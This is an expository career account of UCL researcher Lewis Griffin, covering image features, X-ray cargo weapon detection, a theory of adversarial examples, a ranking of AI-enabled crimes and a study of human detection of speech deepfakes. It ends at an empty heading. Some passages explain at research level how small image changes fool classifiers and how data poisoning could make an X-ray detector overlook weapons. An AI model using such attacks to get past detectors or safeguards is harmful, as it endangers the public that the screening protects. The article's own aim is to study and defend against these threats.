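# Lewis Griffin: a career at University College London, from image analysis to AI crime

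## Education, first posts and the study of image structure, 1992 to 2012

Lewis D. Griffin is a computer scientist at University College London (UCL). He first worked on medical images, and later on X-ray security screening, crime that uses artificial intelligence, and language models, which are programs trained to predict text. The bibliographic database page *Lewis D. Griffin* lists at least 76 papers from 1992 to 2023. Many of the early ones are about how a computer should describe an image before anyone has specified what to look for.

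The public record of Griffin's education is incomplete, and this outline of his early career relies on the bylines of his papers, which give workplaces but not degrees. His publication list begins in 1992. *Multi-Scale Hierarchical Segmentation* (Griffin, Robinson and Colchester, 1993) gives the Department of Neurology of the United Medical and Dental Schools (UMDS) at Guy's Hospital, London, as the address. The Science and Engineering Research Council, a British public funder, paid for the work. The list has only one paper between 1995 and 2001, followed by studies of medical image registration (lining up two scans of the same anatomy) and of image structure. *The Second Order Local-Image-Structure Solid* (Griffin, 2007) gives his affiliation as UCL, and a 2009 byline names the computer science department. His UCL appointment therefore dates from between 1993 and 2007.

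### Features, classifiers and neural networks

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one brightness value for each pixel. A single value carries little information about what the image shows. A feature is a measurable local property of the image, such as an edge or a blob, and programs use features to describe or classify the whole image. They usually measure a feature with a filter, a small grid of weights laid over a patch of the image. The program multiplies each brightness value by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. A filter with the weights +1 and −1 side by side gives a large response at a sharp vertical edge and zero where the brightness is uniform.

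A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several categories, such as "wool" or "cork" for a photograph of a material. A nearest-neighbour classifier, one of the simplest kinds, compares the features of a new image with those of labelled examples and copies the label of the closest. A neural network is a classifier or generator built from many simple connected units. Training repeatedly adjusts the units' settings until the network's outputs match the known answers in the data.

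Until about 2012 Griffin worked mostly on designed image features, where a person chooses the filter weights, usually from a mathematical argument about what matters in images. These features need no training examples of their own, and their designer can state exactly what each one responds to. The alternative is to let a training procedure set the weights. Features learned this way can fit the task more closely, but the network must be trained on enough labelled examples.

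### Dividing an image at several scales

Griffin first worked on segmentation, the division of an image into regions that correspond to objects. A program that helps a doctor read a scan has to find an organ before it can measure it. Most methods of the time produced either outlines or a flat partition, and neither could represent one object as part of another. In *Structure-sensitive scale and the hierarchical segmentation of gray-level images*, Griffin, Colchester and colleagues (1992) therefore built a hierarchy of regions within regions. Alan Colchester and Glynn Robinson were Griffin's regular co-authors in these years, and David Hawkes joined them on that paper. The same group also worked on the shape of anatomical structures. An abstract in the digital library of SPIE, the optics society, describes a method that joins neighbouring points into triangles and derives an outline and a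 skeleton from them, without needing a complete boundary first.

A hierarchy of regions still leaves out scale. Griffin, Robinson and Colchester gave the example of a tree with few leaves. Up close, it is a connected mesh of twigs and leaves. From further away, the thin twigs vanish and the leaves seem to float. From further still, the leaves merge into one tree-shaped blob. Blurring an image has the same effect as stepping back, so a single object can split into pieces and merge again as the blur increases. A program that examines only one level of blur will miss this. The 1993 algorithm worked on the whole stack of progressively blurred copies, called a scale-space, and divided it into connected volumes. A slice through a volume gives the object's shape at that scale.

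At each level of blur, the algorithm starts with every pixel as its own region. It links each region to the neighbour across its weakest border. Linked regions merge, and the procedure repeats until one region covers the image. The record of merges is the hierarchy. The algorithm uses no fixed threshold to identify edges, so a change in the image's overall brightness or contrast does not alter the result.

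When regions are merged this way, a smooth background clusters within a few rounds while a textured object beside it is still in fragments, and in the next round the background absorbs some of the fragments. To prevent this, the algorithm checked each group before merging it. If a border inside the group was stronger than the weakest border around it, the algorithm removed regions from the group until that was no longer so. It calculated the strength of a border by multiplying the jump in brightness by an angle that is largest where further blurring would leave the brightness unchanged, which favours edges that persist across scales.

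The second half of the method joins the levels, from the most blurred to the sharpest. Successive levels differ in blur by a factor of 1.155, and the full stack holds 7.43 times as many samples as the original image. Every region at a coarse level must have at least one cause at the next finer level. Finer detail can add to the description but cannot erase a border already found. If one fine region would be the cause of two adjacent coarse regions, the algorithm breaks the fine region into its parts and tries again, down to single pixels if necessary.

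The paper's argument for all this is theoretical, and it gives no accuracy figures on medical scans. The paper also lists things the scheme cannot represent, including shadows and transparent objects, because in both cases two objects occupy the same pixels. Such overlap is normal in X-ray images, which Griffin took up later.

### Basic Image Features

In the 2000s Griffin moved from whole regions to single points and asked how many kinds of structure an image can have around a point. The vision scientist David Marr had proposed that seeing begins with a "primal sketch", a map of edges, lines and blobs. Griffin wanted a principled way to derive such a list of features. Martin Lillholm became his main collaborator on this theory, and they started with simple cases. *Image Features and the 1-D, 2nd Order Gaussian Derivative Jet* (Griffin and Lillholm, 2005) dealt with signals that vary along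 one dimension. The longer-term plan, described in another of the SPIE abstracts, was a vocabulary of perhaps 30 to 150 feature types.

The analysis starts with six measurements at each point in an image: the local brightness, two slopes and three curvatures. These numbers change when the image turns or the light gets brighter, although the structure stays the same. In 2007 Griffin worked out what remains after removing the effects of rotation, reflection and changes of brightness and contrast. Except for points with no slope or curvature, the six-dimensional space of measurements reduces to a three-dimensional solid, shaped "like a flattened lemon", in which each position represents one kind of local structure. Natural images turned out to contain an excess of places where brightness varies in only one direction.

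The solid is continuous, so listing feature types requires dividing it. Griffin, Lillholm and colleagues (2009) divided it by symmetry in *Basic Image Features (BIFs) Arising from Approximate Symmetry Type*. If the +1/−1 filter straddles a line about which the image is mirror-symmetric, its response must be zero, so even one measurement can be evidence about a symmetry. The researchers proved a general test for which filters are sensitive to which symmetries, picked seven symmetry types that each correspond to a single possible set of responses, and labelled every point with the closest type. These seven labels are the Basic Image Features.

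The computation is much simpler than the theory behind it. The program first blurs the image with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped weighted average whose width σ sets the size of structure it will pick up. It then measures slopes and curvatures. In practice one set of filters, the derivatives of the Gaussian, does both jobs in a single pass. Write c00 for the blurred brightness, c10 and c01 for the horizontal and vertical slopes, c20 and c02 for the curvatures in those two directions, and c11 for the mixed curvature. The program multiplies each slope by σ and each curvature by σ², so that results at different scales are comparable. Two intermediate quantities follow:

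λ = ½(c20 + c02)

γ = √(¼(c20 − c02)² + c11²)

The first is the average curvature over all directions, and is positive when the point is darker than its surroundings. The second measures how much the curvature depends on direction. It is zero for a round blob, which curves equally in all directions, and equals the size of λ for a perfect straight line.

The program then scores each of the seven types and labels the point with the highest-scoring one. For example, if a point has c00 = 80, c10 = 3, c01 = 4, c20 = 17, c02 = 1 and c11 = 6, then λ = ½ × 18 = 9 and γ = √(64 + 36) = 10. The remaining setting, ε, controls how readily the program labels a point flat, and is set here to the suggested default of 0.05.

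| Feature type | Score | Value at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | ε·c00 | 4.0 |
| Slope | √(c10² + c01²) | 5.0 |
| Dark blob | λ | 9.0 |
| Light blob | −λ | −9.0 |
| Dark line | (γ + λ)/√2 | 13.4 |
| Light line | (γ − λ)/√2 | 0.7 |
| Saddle | γ | 10.0 |

The point gets the label "dark line". Brightness curves upward steeply in one direction and hardly at all at right angles to it, as it would across a pencil stroke on paper. If the curvature had been the same in every direction, with c20 = c02 = 9 and c11 = 0, γ would have been zero and "dark blob" would have had the highest score, 9 against 6.4 for "dark line". Doubling every brightness doubles all seven scores, so the label stays the same.

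The case for BIFs rested largely on how well they worked, because the symmetry theory did not fully determine how to compute them. The theory allows many more than seven types, and Griffin and colleagues wrote of their choice to use only these seven that "we cannot justify this beyond that it produces nice results". The theory also did not supply a distance for the flat type, so that type's score depends on brightness and on an adjustable ε.

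### Classifying textures

Texture was the best test, because a texture has no outline to recognise and a classifier must rely on local structure. The standard method in the 2000s was to gather filter responses from many images, cluster them into roughly a thousand typical patches, and describe each texture by how often each patch occurs in it. This vocabulary of patches depends on the images used for clustering. Crosier and Griffin (2008), in *Texture Classification with a Dictionary of Basic Image Features*, replaced it with one fixed in advance by geometry. The 2009 paper, which Michael Crosier also co-wrote, gives the details.

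At every pixel the program computes the BIF label at four scales, each double the last. It leaves out the flat type, so there are six possible labels at each scale and 6⁴ = 1,296 possible combinations. The program describes a texture by counting how often each combination occurs. A nearest-neighbour classifier then gives a new image the class of the labelled example with the most similar counts. Since BIF labels do not change when the image turns, a piece of cloth gives much the same counts if it is rotated before being photographed.

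This simple version correctly classified 98.2% of the test images in CUReT, a standard collection of photographs of materials, which was at least as good as any other method with a nearest-neighbour classifier. A version that also compared the counts across shifts of scale reached 98.6%, on a par with methods that used more elaborate classifiers. The other two collections, UIUCTex and KTH-TIPS, are harder because they show the same material from different distances. In 2008 Crosier and Griffin reported the best results known to them on both. In their fuller journal paper of 2010, *Using Basic Image Features for Texture Classification*, they claimed the best results on KTH-TIPS but only equal best on UIUCTex, according to the abstract on the research index CORE. They used the same settings for all three collections, which is good evidence that the fixed vocabulary's success was not specific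 to one of them.

Results on other tasks were more mixed. For recognising objects, Griffin and colleagues added a direction to the labels that have one. Slopes have eight possible directions, and saddles and each kind of line have four. Together with the three undirected types, this makes 23 "oriented" BIFs. Their entry in the 2008 PASCAL challenge, a public contest to recognise 20 classes of object in photographs, finished in the middle of the field, ahead of the other newcomers and behind teams that had tuned their systems over several years. They also used the plain labels to trace cell membranes in electron microscope images of brain tissue. The overlap with hand-drawn membranes was 55%, compared with 48% for a method that compared raw brightness values. That test used only four images for training and four for evaluation.

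### Learned features take over

The advantage of a fixed vocabulary shrank once neural networks could learn their own features from a workable number of examples. Griffin's group measured the difference after it moved into security imaging. In *Detection of concealed cars in complex cargo X-ray imagery using deep learning*, Jaccard, Rogers and colleagues (2016), with Griffin as last author, ran oriented BIFs and several neural networks on the same X-ray scans of freight. They compared false positive rates, the share of harmless scans wrongly flagged, at a setting that caught every car. Oriented BIFs gave 0.35%. Features from an 18-layer network trained on the scans gave 0.22%, while an 11-layer network did worse than the BIFs, at 0.47%. On the 10,000 harmless test scans, the best network raised about 13 fewer false alarms than the BIFs.

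Designed features lost to a deeper network on this task by only a modest margin, but networks kept improving while the seven labels stayed the same. Oriented BIFs remained in use alongside other descriptors. *COVID-19 identification in chest X-ray images on flat and hierarchical classification scenarios* (2020) includes them and a later refinement by Newell and Griffin, which pairs the labels from two different settings and so raises the count from 23 to 484. By the time of *Using Atom-Like Local Image Features to Study Human Genetics and Neuroanatomy* (2022), deep learning was the accepted standard for classifying images. That paper connects the older mathematics to the newer method by treating the Gaussian scale-space as a neural network with a single fixed filter in each layer.

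## X-ray cargo inspection and adversarial examples, 2013 to 2019

By 2015 Griffin's group was publishing on border security, where X-ray scanners can produce more images than people have time to examine. According to *Machines are learning to find concealed weapons in x-ray scans* (2016), a press article about the group, more than 8,000 containers passed through the Port of Rotterdam every day, and only a fraction went through the X-ray machine. Thomas Rogers, one of the researchers, estimated that an operator needs about ten minutes per scan. At that rate, examining 8,000 scans would take 167 people an eight-hour shift.

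Small metal objects are especially hard to find. The scan of a 40-foot container has over two million pixels, and a weapon in it may be less than 50 pixels (about 30 centimetres) across. Because objects overlap in X-ray images, dense cargo can also obscure the weapon's outline. *Automated detection of smuggled high-risk security threats using Deep Learning* (Jaccard, Rogers and colleagues, 2016) calls these objects "small metallic threats", so that malicious readers could not easily find the paper by keyword, and compares their shape to that of hand drills. Griffin calls them guns in a later set of slides, *Unexpected Item in the Bagging Area*.

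Nicolas Jaccard and Rogers were lead authors on the main cargo papers. Edward Morton, another regular co-author, worked for Rapiscan Systems, the American firm that made the Rotterdam machine. Rapiscan and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, paid for the research. The council's grant supported UCL's doctoral training centre in security science. Rapiscan therefore had a commercial interest in the results. Jerone Andrews worked with Morton and Griffin on detecting unusual cargo.

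The group also worked on the simpler problem of checking whether containers declared as empty really were. Jaccard and colleagues describe a 2015 program by Rogers and others that combined Basic Image Features with the position of each patch in the container. It recognised 99.3% of loaded containers and wrongly flagged 0.7% of empty ones. When the researchers digitally added objects equivalent to a litre of water, the program detected 90% of them, with a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

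### Threat image projection

Real scans of smuggled weapons are rare and staging them is expensive, so the group had too few examples to train a neural network. They solved this with threat image projection, which inserts images of threat objects into X-ray scans of harmless cargo.

The method works because X-ray images combine approximately by multiplication. Each pixel records the share of the beam that gets through everything in its path. If the cargo lets through half of the beam and a metal object lets through a fifth, together they let through a tenth. The researchers extracted an object from a scan by tracing its outline by hand and dividing its pixels by the average brightness of the background. If the background is 0.8 and a pixel on the object is 0.16, the object's own value is 0.2. Multiplying that by a cargo pixel of 0.5 in another scan gives 0.1, which is about what the scan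 would have shown if the object had been in that container.

In *Threat Image Projection (TIP) into X-ray images of cargo containers*, Rogers, Jaccard and colleagues (2016) found no significant difference between projected threats and real ones. They also varied properties such as the objects' size, angle and density so that a network would not depend on one view. A network might still learn to spot traces of the insertion instead of the weapon. In the UCL doctoral thesis *Automated analysis of X-ray images for cargo security*, Rogers (2018) proposed a way to test for this.

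For the weapons study, the researchers took 100,000 ordinary cargo scans and inserted threats into half of them, using about 700 images of real objects. They used three quarters of the scans for training and the rest for testing, and no background or threat image appeared in both sets. The network scored overlapping windows of 256 by 256 pixels in each scan, and the highest score became the score for the whole container. The researchers then set the alarm threshold to catch 90% of the threats. The program took about 3.5 seconds per scan and also produced a map showing an officer where to look.

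### Results and false alarms

The best network in the 2016 study wrongly flagged 6% of harmless containers. *A deep learning framework for the automated inspection* (Rogers, Jaccard and Griffin, 2017) reported 95% detection with a false positive rate of 0.4%. The last column of the table applies each rate to 8,000 harmless containers a day.

| Method | Threats detected | False positive rate | False alarms a day |
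|---|---|---|---|
| Oriented BIFs (2016) | 90% | 72% | 5,760 |
| Network trained on photographs (2016) | 90% | 85% | 6,800 |
| Network trained on raw scans (2016) | 90% | 47% | 3,760 |
| Network trained on raw scans and their logarithms (2016) | 90% | 6% | 480 |
| Dual-energy network (2017) | 95% | 0.4% | 32 |

At ten minutes per scan, checking 480 false alarms a day would take 80 hours of work, while checking 32 would take a little over five. The 2017 system also missed half as many threats, 5% instead of 10%.

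The best network had already beaten oriented BIFs at finding cars, and the BIFs were almost useless for finding weapons. A network trained on photographs did even worse, which suggests that features suited to everyday objects help little with small metal shapes in an X-ray. Much of the improvement within the 2016 study came from taking the logarithm of each pixel's brightness, which human operators also do to make concealed items easier to see. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so an object changes the pixel values by the same amount whatever cargo is in front of or behind it. Even so, Rogers and colleagues had not expected it to help a neural network.

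The 2017 system used dual-energy scans, which record two images with X-rays of different energies. Materials differ in how they absorb the two energies, so comparing the images gives information about what an object is made of. The researchers expected the network to use this to dismiss harmless objects with a suspicious shape. They also changed the training so that the program generated "spot-the-difference" pairs of harmless and threat images as it trained. For guns in cargo, Griffin's slides give a less favourable figure than the paper does, with 95% detection and one false alarm in 120 containers, or about 67 false alarms a day.

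All these weapon figures come from tests on projected threats. According to the slides, the test weapons were placed at random, whereas a smuggler chooses a hiding place. Jaccard and colleagues wrote that the system needed testing on real images with realistic placement before anyone used it in the field.

### Other scanners and unknown threats

The group next tested whether data from one type of scanner could make up for a shortage of data from another. They altered images from one source to resemble those from another, but detection transferred very poorly, which they attributed to the difficulty of matching each scanner's blur and contrast. In a separate study, they tried to transfer what a network had learned from photographs to X-rays. About 40% of the visual cues to danger appeared in both. Photographs helped when there were only tens of X-ray images to train on, but gave no significant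 benefit once there were hundreds.

Another limitation of projection is that it requires an existing image of the threat. Anomaly detection avoids this by learning what normal cargo looks like and flagging whatever differs. Andrews, Morton and Griffin trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, only on images of empty containers. They used its compressed descriptions to recognise containers with something inside, with 99.2% accuracy.

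Full containers are harder to inspect because normal cargo varies so much. *Anomaly Detection for Security Imaging*, which builds on the work of Andrews, Morton and Griffin, describes a program that repeatedly splits a collection of image patches by randomly chosen criteria. A patch that is easy to separate from the rest gets a high anomaly score. The evaluation consisted of illustrated examples and gave no error rates.

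Griffin reported that, on parcel images from the Home Office, the British interior ministry, the program flagged 90% of firearms and 18% of ordinary parcels as anomalous. At that rate, 8,000 harmless parcels would produce 1,440 false alarms, far too many for anomaly detection to replace a search for known weapons. Griffin recommended using the two together. Part of the difficulty is that unusual items are often harmless. One of the slides gives the example of two pallets of lemons that look different from each other. The program also relied on a network trained on photographs, which often labelled X-rays of parcels as envelopes or volleyball nets.

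Customs agencies now use similar methods, but people still make the decisions. Utpat, Dhamanikar and Vijayakumar (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution*, describe a system that Indian Customs built for cargo scans. When real examples are scarce, its developers can insert threat images into ordinary scans, as Griffin's group did. Officers examine each scan themselves, with the program's results alongside, and decide whether it is suspicious. The article reports better detection but gives no false positive rate, so its results can't be compared with UCL's. In April 2026 the US border agency asked companies for AI tools because its staff could not analyse scans as fast as they were produced, according to CDO Magazine's *US Customs and Border Protection Seeks AI Tools* (2026). An assessment described in the EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection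 in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) found that a shortage of training images was still holding back weapons detection in baggage and parcels.

### Why small changes fool a classifier

During the cargo research, Griffin also studied adversarial examples, a general weakness of neural networks. He worked with Thomas Tanay, a colleague in UCL's computer science department who, like Andrews, later co-wrote the study of AI-enabled crime. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. With images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. This is puzzling because a network can separate two classes of ordinary test images very accurately, yet a tiny change to almost any of those images can make it choose the wrong class.

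In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the problem and suggested that the space of possible images is full of tiny pockets where the network is wrong. Ordinary test images almost never fall into a pocket, but one is always nearby. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, which became generally accepted. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an image has n pixels, the weights have an average size of m, and each pixel changes by a small amount ε, the total score can shift by as much as ε × m × n. With enough pixels, changes too small to see can therefore shift the score by a large amount. Goodfellow's group argued that deep networks are linear enough for this to apply to them too.

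Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed this. They pointed out that the score of the unaltered image also grows with the number of pixels, so the relative effect of the change stays the same. To check, they trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, first on images of 28 by 28 pixels and then on the same images enlarged to 200 by 200. The enlarged images had over 50 times as many pixels, but the changes needed to fool the classifier were just as visible.

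They also built an image classification problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise. The only way to change its answer was to lighten or darken the right half, which also changed the correct answer. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to cause adversarial examples.

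Tanay and Griffin explain adversarial examples geometrically. Real images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel patterns. A classifier's boundary has to separate the classes within that part, but the training data do little to constrain its direction outside it.

To see the effect in two dimensions, suppose that each image is a point on a sheet of paper. One class is centred 1 unit to the left of the middle and the other 1 unit to the right. Every point is at least 0.5 units to the left or right of the middle and at most 0.01 units above or below it. A vertical line through the middle separates the classes perfectly. To cross it, the point at the centre of the left class has to move 1 unit, which is halfway to the centre of the other class.

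If the line is tilted until it is almost flat, rising only 0.05 units for each unit to the right, the classifier makes no more errors than before, because every point on the left is still above the line and every point on the right is still below it. But the centre of the left class is now only about 0.05 units from the boundary. A step one twentieth as long as before is enough to change its class, and that step is almost vertical, a direction in which real images hardly differ.

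Tanay and Griffin measured the strength of adversarial examples by the angle between a classifier's boundary and the boundary halfway between the average images of the two classes. In the example, this angle is 0° for the vertical line and about 87° for the tilted one. They proved that if the data vary little enough in some direction, tilting a linear boundary in that direction can bring the angle arbitrarily close to 90° with almost no effect on accuracy. In one of their calculations, the variance in the tilting direction was a millionth of the variance in the other direction, and tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changed the classification of only 0.2% of the points.

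Overfitting, in which a classifier fits accidental details of its training examples, can tilt a boundary this way. Regularisation, a setting that discourages overly close fits, limits the tilt. The angle for the classifier of 3s and 7s was about 4° with strong regularisation and about 83° with very weak regularisation. At 83°, the changes that fooled the classifier looked like faint random noise, much like those that fool deep networks. The classifier was most accurate on new digits at an intermediate setting.

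This resemblance was the paper's main evidence that overfitting also causes adversarial examples in deep networks. The mathematics covers only linear classifiers, and Tanay and Griffin presented the extension to deep networks as a hypothesis. Their results also gave a reason to doubt that regularisation would easily solve the problem. After a standard rescaling of the digit images, a regularised classifier misclassified only 1.5% of the test digits, but its angle was about 90°. They wrote that they did not know whether deep networks could be regularised effectively.

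Later surveys treated boundary tilting as one of several possible explanations for adversarial examples. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) discussed it alongside other proposals, including one that training stops moving the boundary once it classifies the training images correctly, which can leave the boundary close to those images. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) also contrasted it with the linear explanation. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) used boundary tilting to explain the effects of adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. It conjectured that this training removes the tilt, so that a change that fools the network has to look more like a difference between real images. This fits the paper's observation that training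 against stronger attacks brought adversarial examples closer to the range of real images, though the paper did not claim to have proved that tilting was the cause.

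## Ranking AI-enabled crimes and testing speech deepfakes, 2019 to 2023

In February 2019 Griffin helped run a two-day workshop on crimes that artificial intelligence (AI) might make possible within 15 years. The results were published in *Crime Science* in 2020 as *AI-enabled future crime*. In a Police Foundation blog post titled *AI enabled future crime*, Greatrix calls Griffin the study's lead investigator. Matthew Caldwell, the first author, wrote the paper with Griffin, who also designed the analysis of the delegates' ratings. Jerone Andrews and Thomas Tanay, who had worked with Griffin on X-ray cargo and adversarial examples, helped review earlier research and organise the workshop.

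The Dawes Centre for Future Crime at UCL paid for the study and co-organised the workshop. The centre looks for ways that technological, social or environmental change could create new opportunities for crime. Webster, in *Charitable trust funding in the justice sector*, credits the Dawes Trust, a charity that funded work against crime, with helping to establish it. According to the *Crime Science* page on Nick Ross's website, the trust granted UCL's crime research institute £3.7 million in 2016 for a professor of future crime. The Dawes Trust's *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2025) lists final payments of £200,000 and £50,000 to the centre, due by June 2026. The trustees planned to close the trust that year, so the centre needs other funders for any later work.

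### How the delegates rated the crimes

Andrews, Tanay and Griffin began by collecting examples from research, news and fiction. These included crimes that used AI as a tool, such as blackmail with a fabricated video, and crimes that targeted AI, such as a thief fooling a phone's face recognition. The organisers also counted acts that were not already illegal, because they assumed that laws could change.

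The workshop had 31 delegates: 14 academics, 7 people from the private sector and 10 from the public sector, including the Home Office and the National Crime Agency. Most worked in the UK. They split into six groups of mixed backgrounds, and each group rated the organisers' crimes, plus any it thought of itself, on four dimensions:

- Harm: the damage to victims or to society, including terror.
- Criminal profit: how far the crime achieves the criminal's aim, which may be money, terror or a ruined reputation.
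- Achievability: how feasible the crime is, given the technology, data and engineering it needs.
- Defeatability: how hard the crime is to prevent, detect or make unprofitable. Despite the name, a high score means that a crime is hard to stop.

The groups rated each dimension separately. They judged harm as if the crime had succeeded, so even a very unlikely crime could get the highest score for harm.

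For each dimension, a group had a grid of 16 squares, arranged in columns of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to form a rough bell shape. Delegates wrote each crime on a sticky note and placed it in a square, with the least serious crimes on the left and the most serious on the right. They could rearrange the notes as new crimes came up. Because the last column had room for only one note, a group could not rate everything as extremely harmful. This method, called Q-sorting, also saves people from arguing about the exact order of the items in the middle.

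After the workshop, the researchers scored the columns from −3 to +3, merged crimes that were nearly the same and averaged the groups' scores. They rescaled each dimension to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. If a hypothetical crime had an average harm score of 1.5, and the harm scores of all the crimes had an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8, its rescaled harm score would be (1.5 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 1.5.

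The last step combined the four scores into one:

severity = min[achievability + defeatability, harm + profit]

The first sum indicates how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second how bad the consequences would be. The severity is the smaller of the two sums. The table applies the formula to two crimes, again with invented numbers.

| Invented crime | Achievability + defeatability | Harm + profit | Severity |
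|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B | −1.0 + 0.8 = −0.2 | 1.5 + 1.9 = 3.4 | −0.2 |

Adding up all four scores would put B first, with 3.2 to A's 2.7. The formula puts A first because B would do great damage but is unlikely to succeed. The researchers then sorted the crimes into eight levels, since an exact order would have implied more precision than they had. They were also unsure how to weight the dimensions, and described their approach as only broadly indicative.

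### The ranking

The paper's abstract gives the number of crime categories as 18, but its text describes 20. UCL's press release, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), also gives 20. Audio and video impersonation ranked first among the six crimes in the top group.

| Crime | Harm | Profit | Achievability | Defeatability (high = hard to stop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation | High | High, but the lowest of its four scores | High | High |
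| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | Moderate | High | Low |
| Tailored phishing | Just above average | High | High | High |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | High | High | Lower | High |
| Large-scale blackmail | Average | High | Relatively low | High |
| AI-authored fake news | Above average | Below average | Above average | Above average |

Impersonation relies on deepfakes, which are audio, video or images made by machine learning to pass as recordings of real people or events. Delegates imagined criminals posing as someone's child on a video call to get money, or releasing fake footage of a politician. They thought that software might not be able to detect such fakes in the longer term, and that fakes could spread by too many routes for anyone to control, so changes in people's behaviour might be the only effective defence. But the paper warned that if people stopped trusting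 recordings, genuine evidence would be easier to dismiss, which would itself harm society.

Attacks with driverless vehicles reached the top group even though delegates thought them fairly easy to stop with the barriers and traffic restrictions that cities already use. This was possible because the formula adds the scores, so a high score for achievability can make up for a low one for defeatability. Tailored phishing, in which a program adapts fraudulent messages to each recipient, scored well because a criminal needs only a few replies to make money. The rating for disruption of AI-controlled systems was based partly on adversarial examples, which suggested that even advanced systems might always have weaknesses.

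Most crimes in the middle group were either harder to carry out or less damaging. One was data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the data that a program learns from. The paper's example was an X-ray threat detector trained to overlook the weapons that a smuggler wants to take onto a plane. Another was automated cyberattacks, which would probe many systems for weaknesses and then attack them all at once. Delegates in 2019 considered these attacks harmful and profitable but were less certain that criminals could carry them out.

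Forgery of art or music came last, with low scores for both harm and likelihood of success. Programs could already imitate a famous painter's style in a digital image, but a forger has to produce a physical object that will satisfy a gallery or auction house. Art dealers also have centuries of experience detecting fakes.

These ratings came from the delegates and are not Griffin's personal forecast. The organisers influenced the outcome by drawing up the initial list, merging similar crimes and choosing the formula. Nobody kept a systematic record of the discussions, so the organisers relied on their own impressions to explain why delegates gave particular ratings.

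The researchers called the results speculative and thought that current events had affected them. During the workshop, for example, news broke of a text generator that its makers considered possibly too dangerous to release, which strengthened the delegates' view that AI-written fake news was achievable. The crimes also varied greatly in scale, and it is hard to compare the "profit" from a terrorist attack with the profit from embezzlement. Greatrix quotes Griffin as saying that people need to identify possible threats from AI, and how these may affect their lives, in order to prepare.

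### Comparison with later crimes

Later cases support the high rating for impersonation. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) lists among recent cases a $25 million theft through a deepfake video call, political robocalls and widespread phone scams with cloned voices. The delegates' reasoning about profit has proved less accurate. They gave profit the lowest of impersonation's four scores partly because they expected criminals to find individuals easier to rob than institutions, but the $25 million came from a company, whose finance worker believed the chief financial officer was on the call.

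There is also evidence for the rating of phishing in a report by researchers from Lancaster University and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce*, from early April 2025, describes the report as new and gives its title as *AI and Serious Online Crime*. According to Lancaster University's summary, *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*, the researchers found that criminals were still at an early stage in using AI but that such crime was accelerating, particularly in phishing, financial crime, romance scams and child sexual abuse material. They attributed the acceleration to AI's ability to automate crime and increase its volume, which had also been the delegates' main concern. The report covers only online crime, so it does not test the rating for driverless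 vehicles.

The workshop's largest omission was sexual imagery, which has no heading of its own among the 20 crimes. Pornography was already the main use of deepfakes when the paper came out. The Independent cited research from June 2020 that found 96% of online deepfakes were pornographic, and nearly all of those showed women. Delegates tended to rate crimes against individuals lower. For instance, they put AI-assisted stalking in the bottom group because they saw no meaningful way to do it on a large scale.

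Later cases show that AI can increase the scale of crimes that harm people one at a time. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, an account of a March 2025 workshop, describes chatbots that manage several romance scam victims at once and cases involving thousands of criminal images. The UK has since outlawed sexually explicit deepfakes made without consent. But according to IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026), investigations of images made with the AI chatbot Grok show how anonymity, national borders and the need for data from platforms can hinder prosecutions.

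### Can people recognise fake speech?

Griffin next took part in an experiment on the crime the delegates had ranked first. Criminals had already used cloned voices in several frauds. In 2019, fraudsters used one to persuade the head of a British firm to send €220,000 to a supplier in Hungary. The experiment, reported in *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), tested how often listeners could tell such voices from real ones.

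Kimberly Mai was the first author, with Sergi Bray, Toby Davies and Griffin as co-authors. The Dawes Centre supported Mai and Bray, according to Scimex's *People struggle to identify speech deepfakes even after training*. Davies is a criminologist who trained as a mathematician. He was a lecturer in UCL's Department of Security and Crime Science from 2016 and moved to a law school in 2023, according to The Conversation's *Toby Davies*. The law school is at the University of Leeds, according to Good Good Good's *Toby Davies*.

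The researchers recruited 529 people online, 281 for a test in English and 248 for one in Mandarin. All the real clips in each language came from one woman reading aloud. To make the deepfakes, the researchers used publicly available models, already trained on recordings of the same two women, to generate speech from the same sentences as in the real clips.

About half of the participants heard 20 single clips and decided whether each was real or fake. The others heard 20 pairs, in which a real and a fake voice spoke the same sentence, and had to pick the fake. They could replay the clips as often as they liked, but nobody told them whether their answers were right.

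Listeners who heard single clips identified 73% of the fakes and 68% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When they heard a real and a fake clip of the same words, they picked the fake 86% of the time, but someone who answers a suspicious call rarely has a genuine recording to compare it with. Results did not differ significantly between the two languages.

The errors on real speech matter because most speech people hear is genuine. Suppose that 100 clips out of 10,000 are fake and that listeners make errors at the same rates as in the experiment. They would correctly flag 73 fakes but also about 3,190 real clips, so only about one flagged clip in 45 would be fake. In practice, people would probably be less suspicious than these participants, who knew that the test included deepfakes, so they would flag fewer real clips but miss more fakes. *I Hear, Therefore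 I Trust* (2026) cites evidence that people who are not listening for fakes do little better than chance, and argues that experiments overestimate human ability.

### Training, crowds and automated detectors

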